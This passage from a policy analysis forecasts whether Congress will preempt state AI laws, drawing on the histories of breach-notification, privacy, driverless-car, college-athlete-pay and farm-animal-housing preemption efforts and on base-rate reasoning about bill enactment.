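Committee chairs mostly advance bills that already have support, so a committee vote is partly a sign of that support, and these rates don't mean that the vote itself multiplies a bill's chances by ten. A forecaster can raise the estimate when a bill advances, but should raise it less if the committee was already expected to approve the bill.

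Preemption can also pass as part of a must-pass bill. Seven of the 27 laws on the staff's list were spending or defense authorization acts. A spending act signed in January 2004 barred every state except California from limiting emissions from small engines, such as those in lawnmowers. A 2005 act to fund the wars and tsunami relief imposed federal standards on state driver's licenses. Mandates still become law this way. The Congressional Budget Office's *Laws That Contain Mandates* lists five laws from 2019, two of which are the annual defense act and a year-end spending act.

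Attaching a preemption provision to a must-pass bill mostly removes the risk that the bill will fail, leaving the risk that negotiators will take the provision out. In 2001 Congress used a defense act to override state laws that might block a toll road through a Marine base in California. The House put another provision for the same road into its next defense bill, but that provision didn't become law. The seven successes don't show how often such attempts work, because the staff counted only provisions that had passed at least one chamber. Many others may have been dropped in private negotiations.

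A 1995 law lets a member of Congress object to a bill that imposes large costs on states without paying for them, but this matters little for preemption. The Congressional Budget Office's *CBO's Activities Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* puts the 2019 threshold at $82 million a year. Preemption usually stops states from regulating, which costs them little, and none of the 23 laws from 1999 and 2000 crossed the threshold. A bar on state AI laws probably wouldn't either.

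### A statistical model of enactment

Nay's *Predicting and Understanding Law-making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2017) estimates each bill's chance of becoming law from its text and from context, such as whether its sponsor belongs to the majority party. To analyze the text, a language model turns words into lists of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers, and then scores each sentence by how closely it resembles the language of bills that passed.

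To test the model, Nay trained it on earlier Congresses and had it predict the outcome of every bill in the next one. He repeated this for each Congress from the one that began in 2001 through the one that ended in early 2015. He ran the whole test twice, once with only the information available at each bill's introduction and again with the latest text and data.

With the data available when a bill was introduced, context alone predicted passage better than text alone. With the latest data, text alone did better, perhaps because members rewrite the bills they expect to pass. Combining text and context worked best in both cases.

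Ordinary accuracy is a poor way to judge such a model, because a useless model could be right more than 96% of the time by predicting that every bill will fail. The model should be judged on whether it gives higher probabilities to the bills that pass, and whether about one in ten of the bills it rates at 10% passes.

For AI, the most useful part of the model is its treatment of context. When Democrats take control in January 2027, a preemption bill will have the advantage of majority sponsorship if a Democrat such as Trahan sponsors it, but no longer if a Republican does. But the model was trained on thousands of ordinary bills, few of which are likely to resemble a nationally contested bargain over AI, and it can't account for whether party leaders are close to a deal.

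### Why the counts point in opposite directions

The inventories list the preemption statutes that Congress passed but not the patchworks it left alone. Suppose Congress passes ten preemption statutes a year and four of them end a patchwork. Each patchwork then has about a 10% chance of ending that year if there are 40 of them, but a 1% chance if there are 400. The inventories would look the same in both cases, so we can't calculate a base rate per patchwork from them.

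These counts also give every statute the same weight. The House Committee on Government Reform Minority Staff list includes a 2005 law that let a federal court reconsider the medical care of one woman, Terri Schiavo, after Florida's courts had ruled. It also includes a 2003 law that displaced rules on unsolicited email in 38 states, which, unlike the Schiavo law, resembles what AI companies are asking for.

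Enactment rates mislead in the other direction, because they count bills, while the forecast is about whether Congress will act on a subject. Members often introduce several bills on the same subject, and at most one or two need to pass. For example, the driver's license standards had also been a separate bill, which the House passed in February 2005. That bill counts as a failure because it never became law on its own, even though Congress enacted its contents three months later.

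Multiplying together each bill's chance of failure would correct for this only if the bills' outcomes were independent. Suppose that ten bills would preempt state AI laws and that each has a 3% chance of passing. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that all ten fail would be 0.97^10, or 74%, which would leave a 26% chance that at least one passes.

That calculation assumes that the bills pass or fail independently, but they all depend on the same party leaders, president and 60 Senate votes. If the ten bills were identical and Congress treated them identically, they would all pass or all fail, and the chance that one passed would be 3%. At the other extreme, if passing one bill always ended interest in the other nine, the ten chances would add up to 30%.

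In a more realistic version, every bill depends on whether leaders of both parties agree to legislate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they do. If they agree, each bill has a 30% chance of passing. If they don't, every bill fails. Each bill still has a 3% chance overall (0.1 × 0.3), but the chance that at least one passes can't exceed 10%, however many bills members introduce. With ten bills that pass or fail independently once there is a deal, that chance is 0.1 × (1 − 0.7^10), or 9.7%.

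Even that may be too low, since leaders could write an eleventh bill or put the text into the defense act. The number of AI bills in Congress is therefore a weak guide to the odds of preemption. The chance of a deal matters much more, and the best historical evidence on that comes from following individual patchworks of state laws over time, including those Congress never acted on.

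## Data breach notification and consumer privacy, where state laws persisted

Congress has left in place two large patchworks of state law on personal data. Every state requires companies to tell people when someone steals their records, and nearly half the states have passed broad consumer privacy laws. In both fields, companies have asked Congress for a single national rule and members of both parties have sponsored bills to create one, but none has become law. Many of the same companies, committees and legislators are now part of the fight over state AI laws.

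### How breach laws spread to every state

California passed the first breach notification law, SB 1386, in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. A business that operates in California must tell Californians when it has good reason to think that an unauthorized person has acquired their unencrypted personal data.

California was still the only state with a breach notification law in February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold the Social Security numbers, addresses and other details of about 145,000 people to fraudsters posing as business owners. The law required ChoicePoint to notify Californians, and after heavy publicity the company told people in other states too (Regan 2009, *Federal Security Breach Notifications*). LexisNexis, Bank of America and Citibank soon disclosed breaches as well. By the end of October, an advocacy group had counted 80 breaches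 in eight months, involving the data of more than 50 million people.

Other states copied California quickly. Twenty had breach laws by early 2006 and 44 by June 2009. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service's *Data Security and Breach Notification Legislation* listed only Alabama, New Mexico and South Dakota as without such a law. New Mexico passed one in 2017, and the other two did so in the spring of 2018.

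Congress tried to legislate throughout this period. Members introduced almost 20 bills on breach notices in 2005 and 2006, and committees approved six of them, but neither chamber held a floor vote on any. Senate committees approved three more in 2007. Congress came closest to a general law in December 2009, when the House passed the Data Accountability and Trust Act by voice vote. The act would have replaced the state rules with a national one, but the Senate never voted on it.

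Later bills made less progress. In 2011 Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a breach notification bill for the fifth Congress in a row, according to Inside Privacy's *Feinstein Introduces Breach Notice Bill* (2011). Hers was one of three that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in that Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Federal Data Security Breach Legislation* (2012). After hackers stole card data from Target and other retailers, senators revived several old bills, but Claims Journal (2014) reported that these faced the same obstacle as before, the dozens of existing state laws. Members introduced at least twelve data security bills in the first half of 2015, and most stalled in committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *2015 Data Breach Legislation Six Month Review* (2015). In June 2018, when every state had a law, a House member's proposal for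 a uniform standard was still a draft, according to Mitchell's *It may be 'wait 'til next year'* (2018).

This history counts against the idea that a crisis will make Congress preempt state AI laws. Data breaches caused a new crisis every year or two, and the publicity led to legislation, but mostly in the states. A state legislature can copy another state's law within months, while Congress must also decide what to do about existing state laws.

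Regan's forecast is also a useful warning. She noted that some observers thought the chance for a federal law was gone by mid-2007, but in 2009 she judged that the odds might have improved because breaches were still in the news and the financial crisis had made Congress more willing to regulate business. The House vote that December seemed to support her view. Seventeen years later, Congress still has not passed a general breach notification law.

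### Why the breach bills failed

The most basic dispute was whether the federal rule should be a ceiling or a floor. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked for a federal law in May 2005, three months after the ChoicePoint disclosure, because it expected the states to create an onerous set of rules. Banks soon made a uniform law one of their top priorities. A floor would have been almost useless to these companies, since they would still have had to comply with every stricter state law.

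State officials also wanted a federal law, and in October 2005, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Congress asking for tough, far-reaching legislation. Consumer advocates and many Democrats opposed any bill that would override stronger state standards. Barney Frank, then the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, complained that businesses asked Congress for preemption whenever the states became too active. Supporters of preemption answered that "rogue" state governments might abuse a law that gave them an active role in notifying consumers. Both camps had gone to Congress, as DeShazo and Freeman's theory predicts, but they wanted incompatible laws.

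The two sides also disagreed about how much risk of harm should trigger a notice. California's law applies whether or not anyone is likely to misuse the data. Companies wanted to send notices only when there was a significant chance of harm, and to make that judgement themselves. InternetNews' *Data Breaches And Congress* describes two Senate bills with different thresholds. One excused data brokers from telling consumers if the brokers found "no significant risk". The other required notice within 45 days if there was a "reasonable risk" of identity theft.

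Evidence on identity theft gave the companies a reasonable case. Federal auditors studied the 24 largest breaches from January 2000 to June 2005 and found signs of misuse in only three. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti studied identity theft from 2002 to 2006 and found that state notification laws had no statistically significant effect on it. Senator Jeff Sessions worried that people would receive so many notices that they would stop reading them. Representative Jan Schakowsky replied that companies could solve this by losing less data. Her side also wanted the notices to embarrass companies into better security, and for that purpose it hardly mattered whether a particular breach led to fraud.

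The dispute over what should trigger a notice made preemption harder to accept, because a federal ceiling with a weaker trigger than California's would have ended notices that Californians were already receiving.

Congress's organization made agreement harder. Eight committees had a claim on the subject in 2005 and 2006. At one point, the House Financial Services Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee each replaced the text of the other's bill with its own. Both bills went to the House floor, but neither got a vote. eWeek's *Congress Still AWOL on Data Breach Disclosures* blamed the failures of those two years largely on such disputes between committees, along with the disagreement over triggers.

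The committees were partly fighting over older rules for particular industries. A 1999 federal law already required banks to protect customers' data, and a 1996 law put similar duties on hospitals, but no industry-specific law covered retailers. In 2007 a lawyer for the American Bankers Association complained that banks were paying for retailers' mistakes because they had to replace the stolen cards. In 2015 a bill from Representatives Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch cleared the House Energy and Commerce Committee with no Democratic votes. Welch, its Democratic cosponsor, voted no because of how it exempted health information, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Data Breach Notification Legislation on the Agenda for 114th Congress*.

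Congress had more success legislating one sector at a time. In 2006, after a breach exposed the data of 26.5 million veterans, it told the Department of Veterans Affairs to write rules for notifying those affected. In February 2009 it required hospitals and other health care organizations to notify patients of breaches. That provision left stricter state laws in force, and it was part of the economic stimulus act, which party leaders were determined to pass. For AI, the equivalent would be a narrow statute that sets minimum standards, lets states adopt stricter ones, and passes as part of a larger bill.

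The breach bills always had sponsors and public attention, but Congress never had a single text that both parties, the main industries and the rival committees could support. The 2009 House bill overcame some of these disagreements, but Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency at the time.

### Following the strictest state

ChoicePoint's decision to notify people outside California was an early example of how companies adapt to a patchwork of state laws. A company can apply the strictest state's rule everywhere instead of working out what each state requires. This works well for deciding when to send a notice, because a company that follows California's standard nationwide will usually satisfy states that require notice in fewer situations.

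It works less well for the details. New York requires companies to notify the affected residents and three state offices, plus the national credit bureaus if a breach involves more than 5,000 New Yorkers. North Carolina has a different list of who must be notified. Florida fines companies $1,000 a day for late disclosure. No single notice can satisfy all of these rules, so companies still need a lawyer or a checklist for each state, but that is a far smaller burden than fifty separate security programs.

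KampaignLab's *US State Privacy Laws in 2026* (2026), a guide for marketers, also recommends building one system to the strictest standard. It says that about 20 state laws come down to five practical tasks. The guide is a trade publication and doesn't show how many companies follow this advice.

Adapting to state laws does not seem to have satisfied companies, because they still ask for preemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has called for a single national privacy law for more than a decade, according to Crenshaw's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (2026). In April 2026, business associations welcomed the latest bill as a way to end "a confusing patchwork", according to the Chamber's *Business Associations Welcome Federal Data Privacy Legislation* (2026).

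Asking for a federal law takes little effort, though, so a better measure of demand is what companies would concede to get one. The bill that the Chamber endorsed in 2026 gives individuals no right to sue and lets companies decide in their own disclosures what data they may collect. A business that found the patchwork unbearable would probably accept stronger federal duties to escape it. Adaptation therefore seems to have made companies less willing to make concessions for preemption, even though they ask for it no less often. Defensive preemption, the theory that costly state rules drive industry to Congress, does not distinguish between asking for a law and making concessions to get it. The distinction matters because the other side in a negotiation wants concessions.

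### How privacy laws spread

California again went first, with a 2018 privacy act that gave consumers rights over the data companies collect about them, such as the right to see it, delete it and stop its sale. Virginia followed in 2021 with a law that other states found easier to copy. It was based on a Washington State bill that never passed. *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (Kerry, 2026) cites an analysis by Jordan Francis of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, which found that every state privacy law except California's uses the Washington bill's structure and many of its definitions.

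Four more states passed privacy laws in 2026: Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont. In mid-November, Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, still counted four new laws for the year. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, puts the total at 24. LexisNexis' *Consumer Privacy Remains Focus for State Legislators* reports that the International Association of Privacy Professionals counted 23 at the end of June. The difference appears to be Florida, which some lists omit because its law is limited to very large companies. Massachusetts may be next, as both its chambers have passed privacy bills. The House vote was 146 to 0, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026).

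Because the state laws share a template, they have conflicted little. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove writes in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) that the laws have more similarities than differences. They all apply to companies in other states, but all exempt data that federal laws already cover, such as medical and bank records, and most exempt small businesses. A company that has prepared for one law has therefore done much of the work needed to comply with another.

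That may be changing. ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026) finds that Republican states are keeping the Virginia model but adding exemptions, while Democratic states are widening their laws to cover more companies and more kinds of sensitive data. Most states let a company collect whatever data is relevant to the purposes in its privacy policy, but Maryland and Connecticut now limit collection more closely to what the company's product or service needs. A company can still follow the strictest state's law everywhere, but that now means collecting less data in every state.

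### Three federal privacy bills

Congress has considered three major privacy bills since 2022. The table draws mainly on Kerry's account.

| | American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), 2022 | American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), 2024 | SECURE Data Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Both parties | Both parties | Republicans |
| State privacy laws | Preempts many, with exceptions | Broad preemption | Preempts nearly all |
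| Lawsuits by individuals | Yes, with limits | Yes, with limits | No |
| Data collection | What the product or service needs, plus listed uses | The same | What is relevant to purposes the company discloses |
| Ban on discriminatory uses of data | Yes | Yes, until its House sponsor dropped it | Much weaker |
| Furthest stage | House committee approval | House subcommittee approval | House subcommittee hearing |

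The ADPPA came out of negotiations among the senior Democrat and senior Republican on each of the House and Senate commerce committees. Three of the four agreed on a text, but Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee, did not. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022. It was the first comprehensive privacy bill to get through a House committee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel*.

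Both no votes came from California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán. Eshoo had proposed an amendment to let states set stricter rules than the bill's. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the committee, voted against the amendment. SiliconANGLE (2022) quotes him as saying that it would throw out a carefully negotiated compromise and leave no true federal standard. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's senior Republican, argued that California had little to lose because the bill was stronger than any state law.

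California's leaders objected to the bill. *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (Axios, 2022) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom told House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, that it did not guarantee Californians the same essential protections as their own law. The state's privacy agency, which had a direct stake, also raised concerns. *Despite historic milestone, US privacy legislation may need tweaks to become law* (Swift and Miller, 2022) identifies preemption of California's privacy regime, including the agency, as the most contentious issue. On 1 September Pelosi praised the committee's work but said that California must be able to keep enforcing its own privacy rights, and she never scheduled a floor vote.

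Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation* reports that Pelosi also argued that states must be free to respond to rapid changes in technology. This objection is harder to meet than Newsom's complaint about weak protections, which Congress can answer by strengthening the bill. Any lasting ceiling on state law will limit what states can do about later technologies. A sunset clause would help, which may be part of the appeal of the three-year freeze in the Obernolte–Trahan AI draft.

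The ADPPA may have had enough votes to pass the House. Kerry writes that influential California members told him they were willing to defy Pelosi if the bill came to the floor, and 48 advocacy groups urged her to allow a vote. The bill's prospects were worse in the Senate, because Cantwell controlled the committee it would have to go through. Pelosi and Cantwell could therefore stop a bill with overwhelming support in committee, long before it could face a filibuster.

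In 2024 Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers, who now chaired the House committee, surprised their colleagues with a new bill, the APRA. A House subcommittee approved it on 23 May, and the full committee planned to amend it and vote on 27 June. McMorris Rodgers dropped its ban on discriminatory uses of data to win over Republicans, but lost the support of many Democrats and civil rights groups. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, opposed letting individuals sue. House Republican leaders reportedly warned her not to bring the bill to a committee vote. The committee canceled the session, and the bill died without another vote.

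After taking control of both chambers in 2025, Republicans set up a working group of their own committee members, which wrote the newest bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats. They introduced it on 21 April 2026, and Obernolte, the Republican behind the AI draft, is one of the sponsors (U.S. Congress, *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act*, 2026). A companion bill would cover banks and other financial companies, so banks may again end up with separate rules.

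The SECURE Data Act follows the template that most states share. Brett Guthrie, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, told a June hearing that the bill was modeled on Kentucky's law, which a Republican legislature and a Democratic governor had agreed on (Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing and Trade Hosts Hearing*). Members at the hearing split along party lines. Pallone had already complained that Republicans had worked without Democrats (Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*).

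The bill has almost no chance of becoming law before it expires on 3 January 2027. In September, the privacy specialist Cobun Zweifel-Keegan called the likelihood of a comprehensive law by the end of the year "vanishingly small" (Quinlan 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). Democrats then won both chambers. Pallone is in line to chair the House committee (Bracy 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*), so the next privacy bill will probably look more like the ADPPA.

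### The dispute over preemption and private lawsuits

The ADPPA and the APRA ran into the same two disputes, over preemption and private lawsuits. A private right of action lets people sue a company that breaks the law, rather than wait for a regulator to do so. Its supporters think government agencies have too few staff to police every company. Businesses fear class actions, in which a small violation that affects millions of people can lead to enormous damages.

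In 2019, Kerry sorted the disagreements over privacy by difficulty and classed preemption and the right to sue as "endgame issues". He thought drafters already had plenty of possible compromises for both, but that choosing one would depend on a political decision once the parties had settled most of the rest. In 2020, he and his colleagues at Brookings proposed that Congress preempt most state privacy laws in exchange for giving people strong protections, including some right to sue. The ADPPA was a version of that trade. Its 53–2 committee vote shows that most of the members who specialized in the subject could accept it.

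State laws affect negotiations over preemption in a way that defensive preemption doesn't explain. Most state privacy laws, including Vermont's new one, leave enforcement to the attorney general. Democrats who demand a private right of action are therefore asking Congress for something that most states have not given their own residents. Democrats can reasonably ask for it in return for giving up the stronger laws that those states might pass later, but to Republicans it looks like a new burden on business.

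The common template also has mixed effects. It gives Congress a ready-made text that companies already know and that has support from both parties in the states. But a federal copy would give little to residents of the states that have already adopted it, and it would take protections away from Californians. The consumers who would gain most live in the roughly 26 states without a law, whose representatives are often the least eager to regulate. The template therefore reduced conflict between states but left supporters of regulation with less to gain from a deal.

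A deal has probably become harder over time. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when the ADPPA passed in committee. By the summer of 2024 the number had more than tripled, and the APRA got only as far as a subcommittee. Kerry argues that legislators from these additional states will now defend their own laws as California's did. This fits Fu and Phillips-Robins's claim that preemption becomes harder once state laws are entrenched. But the bills' authors and party control of Congress also changed, and breach notification does not fit the claim well, because the House passed its notification bill in 2009, when 45 states already had laws.

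Officials who champion strong state laws may still accept federal preemption under certain conditions. Phil Weiser, the attorney general who led the push for Colorado's relatively strict privacy law, was willing to support a preemptive federal law if it protected people at least as well as Colorado's did.

Congress may find it easier to agree on preemption in narrower bills. In June 2026 leading House members of both parties announced an agreement on children's internet safety. The bill included some provisions on privacy and data brokers, and negotiators revised it to meet Democratic concerns about state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). The House agreement is still far from becoming law, but the negotiators were able to bargain over preemption in an election year, while the comprehensive privacy bill split the same committee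 by party.

### How closely AI resembles these fields

The best argument that state AI laws will also persist is that a developer can comply with several of them at once. The laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois share most of their text, and a developer usually offers the same model throughout the country. It can write one safety framework, hire the auditor that Illinois requires and satisfy all three states. The developer would still prefer a single federal rule, but it would have little reason to accept much heavier duties in return. Without those duties, supporters of regulation would have little reason to give up the state laws.

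The politics are similar too. Newsom, who objected to the ADPPA, signed California's SB 53. As in 2022, California Democrats will have a state law to defend in a Democratic House, and the Energy and Commerce Committee will again be central. If AI follows the same course, a bill could win a strong committee vote in 2027 or 2028 and still die because a Speaker or a Senate chair refuses to take it up. Forecasters should therefore not raise the odds of preemption too much after such a vote.

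Pallone's record complicates this argument. As chairman in 2022, he defended a ceiling on state rules against members of his own party because he thought the federal rules were strong enough. He may do so again on AI if Republicans offer federal rules he considers strong enough.

The best argument against comparing AI to privacy is that Congress cares more about AI. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that privacy will rarely be a top concern when Congress is also dealing with the economy, immigration and national security. AI bears on both the economy and national security. Zweifel-Keegan named catastrophic AI risk among the priorities that left Congress no time for privacy in 2026. The White House has also pressed Congress to override state AI laws.

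Supporters of AI regulation also have more reason to want a federal statute. A state can protect its residents from a careless data broker about as well as Congress can, by requiring the company to notify them of breaches and fining it if it doesn't. States are less able to test whether a model could help someone make weapons, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret and held by the federal government. Safety groups might therefore give up state laws in exchange for federal powers that no state could replicate. The dispute over private lawsuits may also be milder, because only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53.

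These differences make a narrow ceiling for frontier developers much more likely than the record on privacy would suggest. They raise the odds of a sweeping bar much less, because it would also override state rules on the use of AI in hiring, lending and housing. Congress would then have to settle the same arguments over discrimination and consumer rights that helped to stop the APRA.

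## Driverless cars, college athletes' pay and farm animal housing

Congress may have failed to act on breach notification and privacy because of something peculiar to personal data. Three unrelated fields help test that. In each, states legislated first and an organized industry asked Congress to override them.

| | First state law | Closest federal attempt | Main obstacle | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
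| Driverless cars | Nevada, 2011 | House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | Senate Democrats' objections on safety and lawsuits | Car bill through a House subcommittee in February; truck rules through a House committee in May |
| College athletes' pay | California, 2019 | Senate passed the Protect College Sports Act, 2026 | Disagreement over terms among colleges and within both parties | House vote planned for the week of 7 December |
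| Farm animal housing | California's egg sales law, 2010 | House passed farm bills with preemption, 2013 and 2018 | House and Senate negotiators removed it | New farm bill through a House committee in March |

The college sports entry is current to early December. The entries on driverless cars and farm animal housing give the latest known steps, so they would need updating if a statute has passed since.

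### Driverless cars

Since 1966 the federal government has set safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers, register cars, write traffic laws and require insurance. Once a federal standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, such as braking, a state can't set a different standard for it. Driverless cars don't fit this division because the car's software does the driving. A state law that requires drivers to pull over for fire engines then, in effect, regulates software. The 1966 statute doesn't block such a law, because there has been no federal standard for automated driving.

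Nevada passed the first driverless-car law in June 2011, and Florida and California followed in 2012. The U.S. Chamber's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* counts 34 states with such laws and asks Congress to end the patchwork.

Congress came closest to preemption in 2017. The SELF DRIVE Act would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of driverless cars, but left them their usual powers over licensing, insurance and traffic. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 54–0, and the House passed it by voice vote in September. A similar Senate bill, sponsored by members of both parties, cleared committee a month later.

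The Senate bill never got a floor vote. Its sponsors wanted to pass it by unanimous consent, which saves days of debate but lets any senator object, and several Democrats did. They thought the safety rules were too weak and wanted a guarantee that injured people could sue rather than go to private arbitration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which made those objections harder to dismiss. The sponsors tried and failed to attach the bill to a spending package that December, and it expired in January 2019.

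The 2017 driverless-car bill had most of what an AI bill would need, including a single text, support from both parties and a long-standing division in which the federal government regulates cars and states regulate drivers. The proposed split between state laws on developing AI and state laws on using it resembles that division. Agreement on which powers states should keep was not enough to pass the 2017 bill, because senators still disagreed about how strict the federal rules should be.

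The current bill has less support than the 2017 one did. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released a draft in January that would be the first federal statute on driverless-car safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers would have to make a "safety case", a documented argument that their vehicle is safe. States could not then block the vehicle's sale and would lose some of their power to demand crash data, according to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Dingell withdrew her sponsorship before the subcommittee vote and voted no, though she still expected an eventual deal. The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11. By June it had gone no further, according to *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a tracker page on wtfvote.us.

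Lawyers who profit from accidents can't be the whole explanation, though the columnist Carney (2026) blames them in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*. Unions also oppose the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), and a company that followed the federal rules could still face ordinary injury suits, according to PolicyRisk.

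Driverless trucks have made more progress in Congress than driverless cars. In May, the House Transportation Committee approved a $580 billion highway bill that its senior Republican and senior Democrat had written together. The bill includes the first federal framework for driverless trucks and passed by a "strong bipartisan vote", according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite that title, only the committee had approved the bill, not the full House. The framework would override state laws that require a human driver in these trucks, according to the office of Rep. Fong, the California Republican who wrote the provisions. The federal government already regulates both interstate trucks and their drivers, so states would give up less authority than they would with cars.

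The previous highway law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, which gave Congress a deadline. But Congress has often extended highway laws for months at a time instead of finishing new ones. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that states were still writing their own rules for driverless trucks in August.

### College athletes' pay

In September 2019 California barred colleges and the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most college sports, from punishing athletes who sold the use of their name, image and likeness, typically in endorsement deals. The law was due to start in 2023, but other states quickly passed their own, several with earlier start dates. A state that held back risked losing recruits to its neighbors. The NCAA gave up its national ban in mid-2021, just after losing an antitrust case in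 the Supreme Court.

The NCAA then wanted Congress to override the state laws and protect it from further antitrust suits. House Republicans wrote the SCORE Act in 2025 to do both, and to keep athletes from becoming employees of their colleges. Labor groups want the opposite, according to Roll Call's *Cruz, coaching legends make pitch for NIL bill on cusp of votes* (2026). House leaders pulled the SCORE Act from the schedule three times.

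The Senate's Protect College Sports Act offered more to the other side. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, wrote it with Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, who had refused to support the 2022 privacy bill. It would override state laws on athletes' pay, transfers and eligibility and give the NCAA a limited antitrust shield. In return, colleges would have to cover sports injuries for five years after an athlete's last game, and the largest programs could not cut women's and Olympic sports below recent levels. According to *College Sports Bill Heads to House Rules Committee Wednesday* (Henderson, 2026), the bill leaves open whether athletes are employees.

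On 28 September the Senate passed the bill 77–22. Republicans voted 50–2 in favor and Democrats 27–20, according to political scientist Kyle Saunders's *Protect College Sports Act Passed the Senate* (2026). The vote is strong evidence that a preemption bill can overcome a filibuster in an election year if it also gives the other party something it wants. Cruz and Cantwell also lead the committee that would probably handle an AI bill.

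The bill then met opposition in the House, even though the NCAA and the four biggest conferences supported it. Colleges disagreed about the Senate text's limit of 20 schools per conference, a provision that had little to do with state law. Southeastern Conference schools such as Georgia accept the limit, while Atlantic Coast Conference schools such as Clemson and Florida State say it puts them at a disadvantage (Mitchell, 2026, *Time is running out for the Protect College Sports Act*). Twenty-one House Republicans signed a letter asking for changes. House leaders released a version that raised the limit to 22 (ABC News, 2026, *House to debate slightly tweaked version of Protect College Sports Act*), but shelved it because any amendment would send the bill back to the Senate with about two weeks left in the session.

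Other House members object to more basic parts of the bill. The Congressional Black Caucus says it does too little for athletes, while some conservatives want it to rule out employee status for them. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, opposes the current text.

The planned House vote has two stages, and the first may be harder. The House must first adopt a rule for debating the bill, and the minority party almost never votes for the majority's rules. If every member votes, Republicans can lose only two of their own votes. *The PCSA Is Getting a Third Version* (Saunders, 2026) reports that no rule in the first week of December got more than 213 of 218 Republican votes, and that those rules passed only because some Democrats were absent too.

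Officials were telling the athletic conferences that the bill had a 40–60% chance of passing. *The Senate's PCSA Gets a House Vote Next Week* (Saunders, 2026) estimates 10–15%. The lower estimate seems more accurate, since leaders needed votes from nearly all of the Republicans who had asked for changes to the bill and were offering no changes. Still, leaders rarely schedule votes they expect to lose, and the White House may be able to persuade some of those Republicans.

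As of 6 December, the state laws remain in force. If the House passes the Senate's text and President Trump signs it, this patchwork will end about seven years after California's law, and a count of past cases should record it as preempted from the date of signing. Otherwise the bill expires on 3 January.

Colleges' support for a national rule didn't settle the matter because they disagreed on what else it should contain. House members also listen to the schools in their own states. A frontier AI bill could run into similar disputes over the threshold for the heaviest duties, with each developer wanting it set just high enough to exempt itself.

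Timing may matter even more for AI. Mitchell says most House Democrats would rather let the college bill die and write their own in January. One of them is Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the bipartisan AI draft, who has told colleagues they can "chart a better path forward" once they hold the majority. Democrats have the same reason to wait on AI, which makes a deal before January less likely even if they want one eventually.

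### Farm animal housing

In 2008 California voters required farms in the state to give hens, calves and breeding pigs enough room to turn around, starting in 2015. Egg farmers feared losing business to cheaper eggs from caged hens elsewhere, so in 2010 the legislature applied the hen rules to all eggs sold in California, including those from Iowa. Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, set stricter standards, including 24 square feet for each breeding pig, and extended the sales rule to pork and veal. Massachusetts voters had passed a similar measure in 2016, and several other states later banned the sale of eggs from caged hens.

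The egg industry first tried a compromise. In 2011 its main trade group, United Egg Producers, and the Humane Society of the United States agreed to seek a federal law that would phase in roughly double the space for each hen over 15 to 18 years and override state rules on hen housing. DeShazo and Freeman's theory predicts this kind of bargain between an industry and its critics, and the two sides agreed on the bill's text. But pork and beef producers fought the bill because they thought Congress might regulate their farms next. It failed in two successive Congresses, and the two groups let their agreement lapse in 2014.

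Similarly, frontier developers and safety groups could agree on a federal AI law and still fail to get it passed if other technology companies see it as the start of wider regulation.

Representative Steve King, an Iowa Republican, proposed preempting state rules without adding federal ones. His provision would have barred states from holding farm goods from other states to production standards that went beyond federal law and the law of the place where the goods were made. The House included it in its farm bills of 2013 and 2018. A farm bill renews crop subsidies and food aid for about five years and is usually considered must-pass. Both times, House and Senate negotiators removed King's provision before the farm bill became law.

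The breadth of King's provision hurt its chances. It could have overridden state laws on food safety, labeling and plant pests as well as cages, so it alarmed state officials who had no strong views on hen housing. Its sponsors also had little leverage. Farm-state members presumably wanted the subsidies more than King's provision, and blocking the whole bill over it would have hurt their own voters.

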